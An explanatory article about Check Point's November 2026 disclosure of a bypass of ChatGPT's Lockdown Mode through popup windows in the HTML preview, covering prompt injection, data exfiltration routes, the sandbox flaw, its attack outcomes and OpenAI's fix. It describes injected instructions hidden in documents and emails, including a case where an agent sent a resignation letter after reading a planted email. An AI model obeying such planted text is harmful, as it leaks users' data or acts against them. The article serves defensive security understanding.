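# The ChatGPT Lockdown Mode bypass disclosed in November 2026

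## What is Lockdown Mode, and what is it meant to stop?

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting in OpenAI's ChatGPT, intended to keep chat data away from attackers. On 5 November 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw that let specially made content bypass it. The flaw was in the HTML preview, which displays code from a chat as a working web page. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

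Lockdown Mode is meant to stop attackers from using prompt injection for data exfiltration, which is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system to someone else. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares it with phishing, except that the target of the trick is an assistant rather than a person. Prompt injection can also serve aims that Lockdown Mode does not focus on. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone hides text in an apartment listing so that an assistant will recommend that apartment over better ones.

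Suppose an accountant has been using ChatGPT to work on a client's tax return. In the same chat, she uploads a report that a stranger emailed her and asks for a summary. The report contains instructions, in type too pale for her to notice, for ChatGPT to collect the client's income figures and send them to an outside website. The accountant gets her summary. If the attack works, the stranger also gets the income figures, and the accountant may see nothing wrong on her screen.

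### The three stages of the attack

Three things have to happen before the stranger learns anything: the instruction arrives, the model follows it, and the data leaves.

Keeping the instruction out is hard because much of an assistant's work is reading material that other people wrote. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which is about the company's AI web browser, an agent may encounter hostile text in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page. Some vendors sell filters that try to detect malicious parts of incoming content. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that these filters do not usually catch well-developed attacks. The better attacks now read like ordinary office correspondence, and detecting them is about as hard as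 detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

The second stage depends on a weakness in language models, which cannot reliably tell a developer's instructions from other text they receive (Privacy Guides, *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026). The accountant's request and the stranger's hidden passage both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which of them has authority. Developers train models to get this right, and the models often do. In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, the attack fails because the model refuses. But the model does not always refuse, and an attacker can try again with different wording.

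The data can usually leave only if some part of the system makes an outbound request, a message to an outside server that can carry data. Lockdown Mode acts only at this stage. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says the setting is meant to help prevent "the final stage of data exfiltration" and does not keep prompt injections out of the content ChatGPT processes. If the accountant had switched it on, the hidden passage would still be in the report, and the model might still obey it and give her a wrong summary. But any attempt to send the income figures out should fail.

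OpenAI's security engineers borrow the terms "source" and "sink" from conventional software security. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The stranger's report is a source and an outbound request is a sink. The engineers also compare the assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive that worker, so a sensible company caps refunds as well as training its staff. Lockdown Mode limits what the assistant can do in the same way.

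### What the setting disables or limits

OpenAI's help page lists six capabilities that Lockdown Mode disables or limits, and covers connected apps separately. It gives little explanation of why each capability is restricted, but OpenAI's other publications explain most of the restrictions.

**Live web browsing** can leak data through the web addresses a model requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can try to get a model to request an address containing private information, such as an email address or document title. Websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so the attacker only has to read the log, regardless of what is on the page or whether it exists.

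Even without Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT defends against this by checking, before it automatically fetches an address, whether an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the index has no match, the assistant either tries another site or shows the user a warning. Lockdown Mode goes further by restricting browsing to cached content, meaning copies that OpenAI already holds, so that no live request leaves the company's network. As a result, search results may be old, incomplete or missing.

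**Images in responses.** To display an image from the web, software must request it from the server that hosts it, and the image's address can carry data just as a page's address can. This is particularly hard to notice because the request can go out in the background while the user reads the answer. With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT does not retrieve images from the web and may not display images in ordinary responses. Users can still upload images and generate new ones.

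Lockdown Mode stops ChatGPT from downloading files from the web to analyse, as it ordinarily can. Like browsing, a download starts with a request to an outside address, so blocking only browsing would achieve little. ChatGPT can still work with files the user uploads, because they involve no such request.

Lockdown Mode completely turns off deep research, a feature in which ChatGPT works through many sources and writes up what it finds. The sources can include the user's own mail, so a long task that nobody is watching closely can combine private data with requests to the outside world. Outside researchers reported an attack of this type to OpenAI in 2025. Their email looked like a colleague's follow-up on a company restructuring and directed the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user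 asked for deep research on the day's emails.

In **agent mode**, ChatGPT operates websites for the user, clicking and typing as a person would. Data can then leave through ordinary actions, such as sending an email. In its post on the Atlas browser, OpenAI gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks the agent to summarise unread emails, and one of them instructs it to forward tax documents to the attacker. The post also describes an exploit found by OpenAI's own automated attacker. A user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. No data was stolen in that demonstration, but an agent that can send such a letter can also send an attachment. Lockdown Mode also disables agent mode.

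**Network access from Canvas.** Canvas is the part of ChatGPT in which the model writes longer documents and code, including small applications that run directly in Canvas. Running code can contact a server, so OpenAI runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment without access to the application around it. The sandbox asks for the user's consent when it detects unexpected communication. In Lockdown Mode, users cannot give that consent. A consent prompt protects users only if they consider it carefully before clicking. OpenAI makes a similar point about link warnings, which people learn to click through when they appear too often.

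Apps connect ChatGPT to outside services such as mail or file storage. They can leak data because a live query goes to another company's servers, and a "write" action, such as posting a message or editing a shared document, may leave data where the attacker can read it. On personal accounts, and on business accounts that customers set up themselves, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections". ChatGPT's personal finance feature and its shopping agents are unavailable. In workspaces that an organisation manages, the setting does not automatically disable every app, and administrators decide which ones remain. The ways data can leak may therefore differ considerably between two people who both have Lockdown Mode on.

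### What it leaves unchanged

OpenAI also lists what the setting does not touch:

- memory, the feature that carries information about the user from one chat to another
- file uploads
- the ability to share a conversation
- whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models
- network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant

Most of this follows from the decision to act only on the last stage. Uploaded files are one of the most common ways for hidden instructions to reach ChatGPT, and Lockdown Mode does not stop them from getting in. Memory can add to the data an attacker could steal, but it does not itself send anything to an outsider. Sharing lets other people read a conversation, but it is a normal feature that the user chooses to use. Model training concerns OpenAI's own use of the data and does not involve third-party attackers.

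Developers can give Codex internet access, for instance to look up documentation, which creates a route for data to leave. OpenAI handles this risk by means other than Lockdown Mode. The Codex settings screen has an "Elevated Risk" label and an explanation of what changes when a developer grants access, and the developer can restrict Codex to a list of approved sites. Turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT therefore does not cover all of a user's work with OpenAI's products.

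### From February to June 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, dated 13 February 2026, describes Lockdown Mode as already available on four plans for organisations: ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Teachers. The press covered it that month, for example in Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*. Several reports on the November disclosure give the mistaken impression that the setting was only a few months old. The Hacker News, for example, dates its introduction to June 2026.

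On 4 June, OpenAI added a note to its February announcement saying that Lockdown Mode was rolling out to personal and self-serve business accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that the personal plans included the free one. A hospital on the healthcare plan could therefore have used Lockdown Mode from February, while a freelance accountant had to wait until June.

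OpenAI slightly broadened its description of who needs Lockdown Mode between February and June. In February, it said the setting was for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and the security teams of prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it. In its June note, OpenAI described the setting as being for people and teams who want "a more conservative ChatGPT experience" when they work with sensitive information. The help page still includes the sentence "Lockdown Mode is not intended for everyone."

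### What "deterministic" means

In its February announcement, OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain tools. OpenAI does not define "deterministically", but its example makes clear that the restriction works the same way every time. When browsing is limited to cached pages, no live request goes out, regardless of what the model has read or how it interprets its task.

Training, by contrast, makes a model less likely to obey a hidden instruction, but the result still varies from one attempt to the next. The restructuring email, for example, succeeded in half of its trials. Two months before the launch, OpenAI wrote that the nature of prompt injection "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". Lockdown Mode is consistent with that statement. OpenAI still offers no guarantee about what the model will do when it reads a hostile document. Instead, it applies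 a firm rule to the connection between the model's tools and the internet, where such a rule is possible.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) singled out this property when the setting reached personal accounts, writing that the mechanisms "are not evaluated by AI systems that themselves can be subverted". If a safeguard uses a second model to check whether a request looks suspicious, a cleverly written text might fool both models. Switching a feature off avoids this weakness because it doesn't rely on a model's judgment.

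Willison also concluded that if such a setting is necessary, ChatGPT does not offer robust protection against a determined attacker by default. That seems fair, though the default defences do include the check on web addresses, the sandbox and the model's training. These rely at some point on detection or on the judgement of the model or the user, and OpenAI presents them as layers that reduce risk.

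A deterministic restriction, such as a rule that blocks live browsing every time, affects only the features it covers. OpenAI does not name the HTML preview, which Check Point used to bypass Lockdown Mode, among the capabilities it lists as disabled or limited.

### How OpenAI describes the remaining risk

OpenAI never presented Lockdown Mode as complete protection. According to OpenAI's help page, the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", and data could still get out through an app that is switched on, through features that interact in ways nobody foresaw, or through a method of attack that nobody has found yet. The caveat predates Check Point's report, since The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quoted almost the same words at the time of the June rollout. Check Point did discover a new technique, as the caveat anticipated, but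 the caveat was of limited use as guidance because it didn't indicate which feature users should be careful with.

Between June and December, OpenAI changed its answer to the help page question "Is prompt injection a major risk?" In June, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", though its impact "could grow as attackers develop more sophisticated methods". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* quoted both phrases. By December, OpenAI no longer said whether the risk was major. It called prompt injection "a known security risk when an AI system processes untrusted content" and added that Lockdown Mode closes some routes but does not eliminate all risk.

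The June answer was milder than OpenAI's December 2025 description of prompt injection as "one of the most significant risks we actively defend against" in its Atlas browser. The two statements can both be true if the June answer was about how often attacks happen and the December 2025 statement was about how much damage they could do. OpenAI's November 2025 report that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers" would support the June answer. The December 2026 answer does not address how often attacks happen, so it does not imply that they have become common.

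Two smaller changes concern what the setting does. In June, according to Help Net Security, Lockdown Mode on personal accounts blocked all write actions and all live connections to outside services. According to the December page, it blocks them when they conflict with the setting's protections, which leaves OpenAI more room to decide case by case. The June rules also prevented users from having Lockdown Mode and Developer Mode, another ChatGPT setting, on at the same time. The December page no longer mentions this restriction.

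The help page gives neither a date nor a reason for the change that made OpenAI's answer about risk firmer. OpenAI may have been responding to Check Point's findings or the publicity in November, but a routine rewrite would explain the change equally well.

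## How did the HTML preview let content past Lockdown Mode?

The HTML preview displays a web page inside a restricted part of the chat. Check Point found that a page there could open a popup window where those restrictions did not apply. OpenAI's browser settings for the preview allowed such popups, and a separate check in ChatGPT that was meant to stop them missed some. Lockdown Mode also did not apply to anything that loaded in the new window.

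Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research described the cause in a report of 5 November 2026. The details here come from press reports and commentaries that quote or summarise his report. Because they share that source, their agreement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI's repair is better evidence because it removed the same browser permissions that Check Point had blamed, according to Antipov (2026) in *У ChatGPT нашли выход из режима изоляции*.

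### Why displaying a page means running code

ChatGPT can put the code it writes in a code block, a box separate from the rest of the answer. According to OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*, this makes code easier to read, edit, copy, preview or run, though the options vary with the user's device, plan, model and workspace settings. If the code is HTML, the language of web pages, the preview shows the finished page. Suppose the accountant from the earlier example asks for a form that works out a client's quarterly tax payments. The preview gives her a form she can type numbers into, rather than a block of code she has to save and open in a browser.

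The form works because a web page can contain a program as well as text. HTML sets out the headings, boxes and buttons, and the programming language JavaScript makes them respond to the user. The browser must run the JavaScript to show a working form, so anyone who opens the preview runs a program on their own device. Ordinary websites do this too, but the preview runs the program within an application that holds the user's private conversations.

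ChatGPT usually writes that program, but someone else may have decided its contents. Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, lists a prompt, a custom GPT and a shared chat as possible sources of risky code. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT configured with someone's own instructions, so its pages may follow its creator's design. A shared chat is a conversation published at a link, so any pages in it were made at someone else's direction. In both cases, the user who opens the preview may know nothing about that person.

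The preview therefore needs to treat every page as untrusted. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) discusses a separate flaw in the same feature and explains that untrusted code could interact with OpenAI's systems and reach private data if it isn't tightly sandboxed.

### The intended protection

OpenAI placed the page in a frame, an area of one web page where the browser displays another. News sites commonly use frames to show maps and videos from other companies. A frame keeps the two pages' code apart, so a script in the video player does not run as part of the article. ChatGPT's preview used two frames, one inside the other.

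Browsers also normally prevent one site's scripts from reading another site's data, so a shop open in one tab cannot read a bank balance in another. A sandbox can extend this separation by making the browser treat a framed page as if it came from a different site than the one displaying it. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the preview's sandbox kept pages from directly reading ChatGPT's cookies and local storage. Cookies are small pieces of data that, among other uses, keep a person signed in. Local storage holds larger amounts of data that a site keeps in the browser.

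This separation mostly restricts what a page can read. It does much less to restrict what the page can send, which can include data sent through a request for an image. A page in the preview can also contain sensitive data without reading any cookies. If the accountant asks for a chart of her client's income, the page already contains the income figures when it loads.

The sandbox's permissions control some of these other powers. Under the HTML standard, which browsers follow, a sandboxed frame starts with nearly all abilities turned off. A page in it cannot run scripts, submit forms, open popups or redirect the page around it unless the developer turns those abilities back on individually. A preview of working pages must allow scripts, for example, or the accountant's form would appear but calculate nothing.

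Popups involve two separate permissions. The first lets a page in the frame open new windows, but the sandbox's restrictions still apply to them. The second lets them open as ordinary windows, without the restrictions. The second permission has legitimate uses. For example, a news site might sandbox an advertisement but still want the advertiser's website to work normally when a reader clicks through to it. If the restrictions still applied there, the advertiser's order form might not work.

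These permissions don't control whether a page can load pictures or other material from an outside server. OpenAI used its own scripts for that. *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the scripts intercepted these requests, along with attempts to open new windows, and allowed them only if the user approved. If the accountant's form tried to fetch a company logo from the web, she would see a dialog before anything left the preview.

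### The published cause

The sandbox had both popup permissions switched on, so the browser let a page in the preview open a window that could behave like any other. The Hacker News quotes Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, as saying that "the underlying sandbox permissions still allowed popups and permitted them to escape".

That left ChatGPT's own check as the only thing preventing an unapproved popup. The check intercepted direct attempts to open a window, but it did not cover every frame. A page could open a popup from an uncovered frame without triggering the approval dialog.

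Lockdown Mode did not restrict the new window because it limits only particular features of ChatGPT. It does not control the rest of the user's browser or computer, where an ordinary window can contact any server. The listed restrictions could still be working, with browsing limited to cached pages and agent mode off, because the popup did not depend on either feature. In Smadja's words, the preview "provided an alternative path around that security boundary".

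No published account says that the popup, once outside the sandbox, could read ChatGPT's cookies or local storage, and the browser's separation of websites would normally prevent that. But this separation did little to protect the conversation itself, because a page can contain text from the chat before any popup opens.

The flaw was in the HTML preview, so it affected more than one version of ChatGPT, according to iGuRu.gr's *Κενό ασφαλείας στο ChatGPT* (2026). But Check Point gave its most serious demonstration in the desktop app, where the popup could open without a click.

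It is unclear how long the gap existed. Duggan and Brinsa both date the preview to February 2026, the month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode. Duggan notes that Check Point does not say when OpenAI set the popup permissions. They may have been there from the start, or OpenAI may have added them later to make some kinds of page work. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, so the gap was open for less than eight months in either case.

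### Why the browser's restriction is stronger

Suppose an accountancy firm wants to stop its staff from making payments over £500 on the company card. It could ask the bank to decline any larger payment in any shop. Or it could leave the card unlimited and ask its usual suppliers to phone the office before a large sale. This works well with suppliers who received the request, but any other shop will take the payment, and the bank will approve it.

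When the sandbox's popup permission is off, the browser blocks popup windows, and the page cannot override that. ChatGPT's check left the permission on, so OpenAI had to intercept each use of it.

The main difference between a browser's sandbox and a check in the application's own script is coverage. The browser applies the sandbox's restrictions to everything inside the frame, including any nested frames, and a nested frame cannot give itself a permission that the outer one lacks. The developer therefore does not have to predict how a page might be built. The application's check applies only where the developer has put it, so missing one place is enough to defeat it, and whoever writes the page can look for that place.

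A script of this kind also runs alongside the code it is supposed to control, and in the preview that code could come from an attacker. The browser enforces its permissions from outside the page, where the page's scripts can't change them. Getting past a permission that is switched off generally requires finding a security flaw in the browser. This bypass didn't need one, because the browser was following its settings.

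The published accounts do not give a reason why OpenAI allowed popups when the stricter option was available. One plausible explanation is that a sandbox permission is either on or off, with no setting for asking the user first. A developer who wants to let people open links from a preview after approving them has to leave the permission on and build the approval step separately. The permission to escape the sandbox could have had a similar purpose, since many websites would not work properly under the preview's restrictions.

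Strict sandboxes can cause practical problems. In *Safari shows a blank HTML Preview in ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, theodemaxx reported that previews stayed empty in Safari but worked in other browsers. A reply suggested that Safari tends to be stricter about sandboxed frames, but also that a recent version of Apple's operating system might have a bug. The thread does not establish the cause and does not concern popups, but complaints like this give developers a reason to loosen a sandbox.

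An application's own check can still help by telling the user what a page is trying to do, which a browser doesn't do when it silently blocks the action. If the underlying permission is off, the check is also a second barrier, and a gap in it does little harm. In ChatGPT's preview, the approval dialog was the only barrier to popups.

### Did Lockdown Mode cover the preview?

Brinsa's subtitle describes the preview as "a convenience feature the lockdown never named" because OpenAI's list of restrictions omits it. This criticism is fair, since a customer who read the list carefully would have had no reason to think about code previews. Customers who accept a slower, narrower product for security can reasonably expect protection everywhere their data can go.

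OpenAI may have considered the preview when it built Lockdown Mode. iGuRu.gr reproduces a screenshot of a Lockdown Mode warning about an attempt to reach an outside resource, next to a screenshot of an HTML preview. The warning probably came from the preview, and if so, Lockdown Mode had some effect there. The list also includes network access from Canvas, and Willison regards HTML previews as the latest version of what OpenAI used to call Canvas. OpenAI may have thought the preview was covered under the older name.

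The available evidence suggests that the preview had several protections and that the gap was in how they worked together. Adding "HTML previews" to the list of features would have made the list more accurate, but it would not have blocked the popups. If OpenAI had instead overlooked the preview, a more complete list might have prevented the problem.

### What the language model had to do with it

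Antipov says that Bukhteyev found the weak point in the preview mechanism, not in the language model, and the published cause supports this. The browser permission and the incomplete check would have behaved the same way whichever model had written the page. Training a model to recognise hostile instructions more reliably would not have changed either.

Some coverage blurs this distinction. TechRadar, for instance, summarises the finding as showing that "prompt-injection attacks could evade built-in protections". That is true if it means the application's protections, but readers could easily think Check Point had found a cleverer way to get ChatGPT to follow injected instructions, which would be a different kind of discovery.

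In some attacks, a malicious prompt or custom GPT leads ChatGPT to write the harmful page, and the model could still stop the attempt by refusing. But Lockdown Mode exists for cases where the model does not refuse, so it had to restrict pages written under an attacker's influence.

ChatGPT's check was ordinary software that applied a fixed rule, much like the deterministic restrictions that Willison had praised in June. No model judged whether a request looked suspicious, so no one had to persuade one to let the popup through. A gap in a fixed rule is as reliable as the rule itself, so a page that opened a popup where the check was missing did not need luck to get past that stage.

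## What could an attacker have done, and what did the victim have to do?

Check Point described four ways to misuse the popup. An attacker could copy chat messages without the user noticing, pass off malware as a ChatGPT update, sign the user out and show a fake login page, or display other phishing content in a window that looked like part of ChatGPT. Duggan, who read Check Point's report but did not watch its videos, writes that each has a demonstration video. Other accounts suggest that Check Point demonstrated some more fully than others.

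Lockdown Mode is designed to prevent only one of the four, the theft of messages. The other three depend on deceiving a person and would have been just as dangerous with the setting off.

### Where an attack could start

According to the published accounts, an attack could start with a malicious prompt, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat. Check Point told TechRadar that the origin could vary "depending on the scenario", so some starting points may not have led to every outcome.

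Users normally type their own prompts, and the accounts do not describe how a malicious one would reach them. One possibility is that the user copies it from someone else. People share prompts that have worked well for them, and someone who pastes in a long one may not read all of it.

With a custom GPT, the victim chooses to use a tool that a stranger has configured. The stranger may use the name and description to advertise something useful, such as help with tax returns. Creators ordinarily can't read what other people type into their GPTs, so a user may feel safe entering confidential figures.

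A shared chat needs only a link, and the person who opens it does not need a ChatGPT account.

How much an attacker can steal depends on where the attack starts. If the accountant from the earlier example uses a malicious tax GPT, she will tell it her client's income, because it cannot help her otherwise. If she opens a stranger's shared chat, the text is the stranger's, so she has nothing to lose from that conversation until she adds to it. But a fake update window works equally well on someone who has typed nothing.

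Check Point demonstrated the theft with a custom GPT. None of the accounts describes a demonstration that began with instructions hidden in an uploaded document, although such documents are a main reason to turn on Lockdown Mode. The term "malicious prompt" may be meant to include such instructions.

### Why the theft was zero-click

While the victim was talking to the researchers' GPT, it sent chat messages to a server the researchers controlled, according to Brinsa. This worked with Lockdown Mode on. *ChatGPTs ekstra sikkerhed er usikker* (Allan, 2026) reports that the user in the researchers' tests did not click a link or approve the transfer.

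The demonstration took place in ChatGPT Classic, a desktop app built on Electron, a framework for packaging web code as a desktop program. Web browsers normally block popups unless the user has just clicked or pressed a key. ChatGPT Classic did not require a click, so a page in the HTML preview could open a window by itself. ChatGPT's approval dialog did not appear either, because of the gap in its popup check, so the user had no decision to make.

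"Zero-click" describes only this last step, in which the data leaves. Duggan writes that Check Point said the theft needed "zero user interaction", but he also explains that it happened because the user was talking to the GPT. The term is best known from phone spyware that can infect a device through a message its owner never opens. In Check Point's demonstration, by contrast, the victim had to be using ChatGPT Classic, open the malicious GPT, and type something worth stealing.

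Some coverage omits these conditions. *У ChatGPT знайшли спосіб обходити захист і викрадати історію листування* (InternetUA, 2026) states that an open chat tab was enough for the leak. Brinsa and iGuRu.gr describe messages leaking during a conversation, which is more specific and probably closer to what Check Point showed.

These conditions reduce the number of people who were at risk, perhaps by a lot. InternetUA calls ChatGPT Classic an outdated program, and none of the accounts estimates how many people still used it. But the usual advice about suspicious links and requests would not have helped someone who met the conditions. The accountant could have refused every odd request for the rest of the day and still had the figures stolen. Her only real chance to avoid the theft came earlier, when she decided to trust a stranger's GPT.

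Brinsa writes that the victim "saw nothing and approved nothing", and iGuRu.gr also calls the transfer silent. Neither explains why the victim would not notice a new window, so it is hard to judge how likely an attentive user was to catch the attack.

### Windows that looked like part of ChatGPT

In the desktop app, the popup kept ChatGPT's icon, and the attacker could choose its title and contents. Check Point used it to show a fake ChatGPT update notice that urged the user to download malware. Desktop programs often announce updates in a separate window, so the request would not have looked strange.

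In this attack, the victim had to click a link, because the desktop app did not download files automatically. She would normally also have to open the file before it could do any harm. The attack was therefore not zero-click, as Antipov also notes. That distinction is easy to miss in the summary that Check Point's Eli Smadja gave The Hacker News, which mentions malware delivery and "zero-click data exfiltration" in one sentence, but "zero-click" applies only to the exfiltration.

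The researchers also found that they could reload the main ChatGPT window and sign the user out. People who have just been signed out expect a login page, so a false one would be most believable then. The accounts differ slightly on how much of this Check Point showed. iGuRu.gr, whose article closely follows Check Point's presentation, reports that the researchers demonstrated the forced sign-out and that it "could" lead to a false login page. Brinsa is similarly careful, as is 송 (2026), in *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다*. Duggan treats the sign-out and the login page as a single scenario with its own video. The sign-out is therefore well supported, and the false login page is at least a realistic next step.

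The fourth outcome is the most general, because an attacker who controls the contents of a window can put anything in it. InternetUA gives payment forms as an example. The fake update is another, and it is the only one most accounts describe in any detail.

A common defence against phishing is to check a page's address before typing anything into it. Browser popups normally show the address, but desktop app windows often do not, so the user has to judge by the icon, title and design. In this case, the icon was genuine, but the attacker controlled the title and design.

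| Outcome | Where shown | What the victim had to do | What was at stake | Demonstrated or possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent theft of chat messages | ChatGPT Classic | Talk to a malicious custom GPT, with no click or approval | The conversation, and possibly more | Demonstrated |
| Fake update leading to malware | ChatGPT Classic, with a browser version also described | Desktop: click a download link. Browser: click in the preview. In both cases, normally also open the file | The victim's computer | Fake update demonstrated on the desktop; accounts do not make clear whether Check Point also showed the browser version |
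| Forced sign-out, then a false login page | ChatGPT Classic | Type a password into the false page | The ChatGPT account | Sign-out demonstrated; most accounts present the login page as possible |
| Other phishing content | Not stated, apart from the fake update | Believe the window and act on it | Passwords, payment details or anything else the victim enters | Duggan mentions a video; other accounts describe mainly the fake update |

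### How browsers differed

The flaw also existed when people used ChatGPT in a browser, but the browser's popup rule made it harder to exploit. Brinsa reports that the victim first had to click inside the preview. InternetUA puts the click slightly earlier, on the label that opens the preview. By either account, the attack needed at least one click.

Requiring one click is a weak defence here because the victim may not know what the click allows. If a preview contains a tax form, the accountant will click in it to enter her numbers, with no reason to think that the click also lets the page open a window. Silent theft in a browser was therefore plausible, but according to iGuRu.gr, Check Point demonstrated the theft only on the desktop.

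Malware was in one respect easier to deliver through a browser than through the desktop app. Once the popup was open, the browser did not block an automatic download, whereas in the desktop app the victim had to click a link. The attacker had to send only a link to a shared chat. 송 writes that this link was enough for the download, with no account needed, but omits the click in the preview that Brinsa describes. A downloaded file also usually does nothing until someone opens it.

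The browser version could reach far more people than the desktop one, including people who had never signed up for ChatGPT. Lockdown Mode is a setting for signed-in users, so the flaw did not bypass it for visitors without an account, but an attacker could still use the flaw to deliver malware to them from a page on ChatGPT's website.

### How much data could leave?

The accounts disagree about which data the malicious GPT sent. iGuRu.gr and Brinsa write that it sent "chat messages". Allan refers to messages and to information from the conversation. Antipov first refers to a whole conversation and later to messages from it. Duggan writes "the whole chat history", TechRadar's headline uses "entire chat history", and InternetUA describes an archive of chats. 송 also lists uploaded files.

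Part of the disagreement may come from the word "history". ChatGPT users tend to think of their history as the list of past conversations beside the chat, which may go back years. Developers often use "chat history" for the messages so far in a single conversation, since an app has to send these to the model again each time the user writes something. Duggan's phrase would be accurate in the developers' sense if the GPT sent every message from its current conversation. A journalist who took it in the users' sense could easily report that the GPT sent all their past conversations.

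For the accountant, the difference is between losing one client's figures and losing those of every client she has ever discussed with ChatGPT.

None of the accounts defines the term, but they make the narrower reading more likely. In the most detailed descriptions, the GPT passes on messages while the user talks to it, so it has access to the current conversation. No account explains how the GPT or the popup would have obtained older conversations. TechRadar's article doesn't support its headline on this point, as the text mentions only "sensitive data".

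Check Point's comments on a separate bug in the same preview support the same conclusion. The company told The Hacker News that the other bug, which allowed account takeover, differed from the popup flaw in that it let an attacker's code make requests to ChatGPT in the victim's name. Such requests could plausibly retrieve old conversations. The contrast suggests that the popup flaw did not provide the same access.

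The forced sign-out shows that the attacker's content could affect the main ChatGPT window, but it doesn't establish the wider interpretation. The browser's separation of websites can let content from another site reload a window while preventing it from reading what is in that window.

Even on the narrower reading, a conversation can include information from earlier chats, because Lockdown Mode does not turn off ChatGPT's memory. It is unclear from the accounts whether the demonstration involved memory.

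The claim about uploaded files has weaker support. 송 attributes it to another outlet, Cybersecurity News, and the other accounts of the demonstration do not mention files. The claim may confuse this flaw with an earlier one. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), published in March, described a flaw in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, and listed "user messages, uploaded files, and other sensitive content" among the things it could leak. The claim could still be partly true of the popup flaw, because the model reads the text of an uploaded file and can repeat it in later answers. An attacker who received the whole conversation would receive any passages the model had quoted or summarised, though not necessarily the file itself.

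The fake login page was the most plausible way for an attacker to gain access to a victim's whole account. If the victim typed her password there, the attacker might have been able to sign in and read all her saved conversations, unless the account also required a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone. This outcome had the widest reach, but unlike the zero-click one, it required the victim to enter her password.

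## How was the flaw fixed, and was anyone harmed?

OpenAI fixed the flaw by removing the HTML preview's permission to open popups, and users did not have to install anything. Nobody has reported a real attack that used the flaw. But the kind of silent theft Check Point demonstrated would leave few traces, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody was harmed.

### From the preview's launch to the disclosure

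Check Point reported the flaw to OpenAI privately and published its findings only after the repair, a practice known as responsible disclosure. The date of the private report is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI took to act.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February, day not published | OpenAI adds the HTML preview |
| 13 February | OpenAI announces Lockdown Mode for organisations |
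| 4 June | Lockdown Mode starts to reach personal and self-serve business accounts |
| Not published | Check Point reports the flaw to OpenAI |
| 18 September | OpenAI tells Check Point that it has made the repair |
| Not published | Check Point retests its technique and finds that it no longer works |
| 5 November | Check Point publishes its report |

The Hacker News reports that OpenAI dealt with the flaw on 18 September. According to Duggan and Antipov, that is the day OpenAI notified the researchers, so OpenAI may have made the change slightly earlier.

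Check Point published 48 days after that. Researchers often wait after a fix so that customers have time to install it, but here there was nothing to install. The accounts include no reason for the delay. Check Point may have spent the time retesting, writing and agreeing a date with OpenAI. The delay also kept any victims from learning about the flaw sooner. Someone whose chats were stolen in June had no reason to investigate until November, and by then her employer might have deleted its network records from the summer.

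### The repair

The preview consisted of one frame inside another. Duggan and 송 both report that OpenAI removed two permissions from the outer frame. One had let pages open popups, and the other had let those popups open without the sandbox's restrictions. The browser applies the outer frame's limits to everything inside it, so a page cannot regain the permissions by adding frames of its own.

Removing both permissions was more than the fix strictly needed, because the permission that lets popups escape the sandbox has no effect once popups are off. But removing it as well protects against a later mistake. If a developer turns popups back on to make a feature work, the popups will still open under the sandbox's restrictions.

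The fix probably makes the preview a little less convenient, because a page there can no longer open a new window, even when the user wants one, unless ChatGPT opens it for the page.

OpenAI made the change on its own servers, according to TechRadar. ChatGPT's web interface loads from those servers, so most people would have received the new settings the next time they loaded it. This is especially useful for an older program such as ChatGPT Classic, whose remaining users may not update it often. Duggan recommends keeping the app updated, but only as a general habit.

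Check Point retested only the technique it had reported, so its result does not show that the preview is free of other flaws. It is also unclear from the accounts whether OpenAI changed ChatGPT Classic to require a click before opening popups. The theft was zero-click because the app opened them without one.

### How long could the gap have been open?

An attacker could get around Lockdown Mode only if the victim had the setting on, the preview existed, and the faulty permissions were in place. OpenAI's announcement includes dates only for the setting. Organisations could use it from 13 February, 217 days before 18 September, and personal accounts began to receive it on 4 June, 106 days before 18 September.

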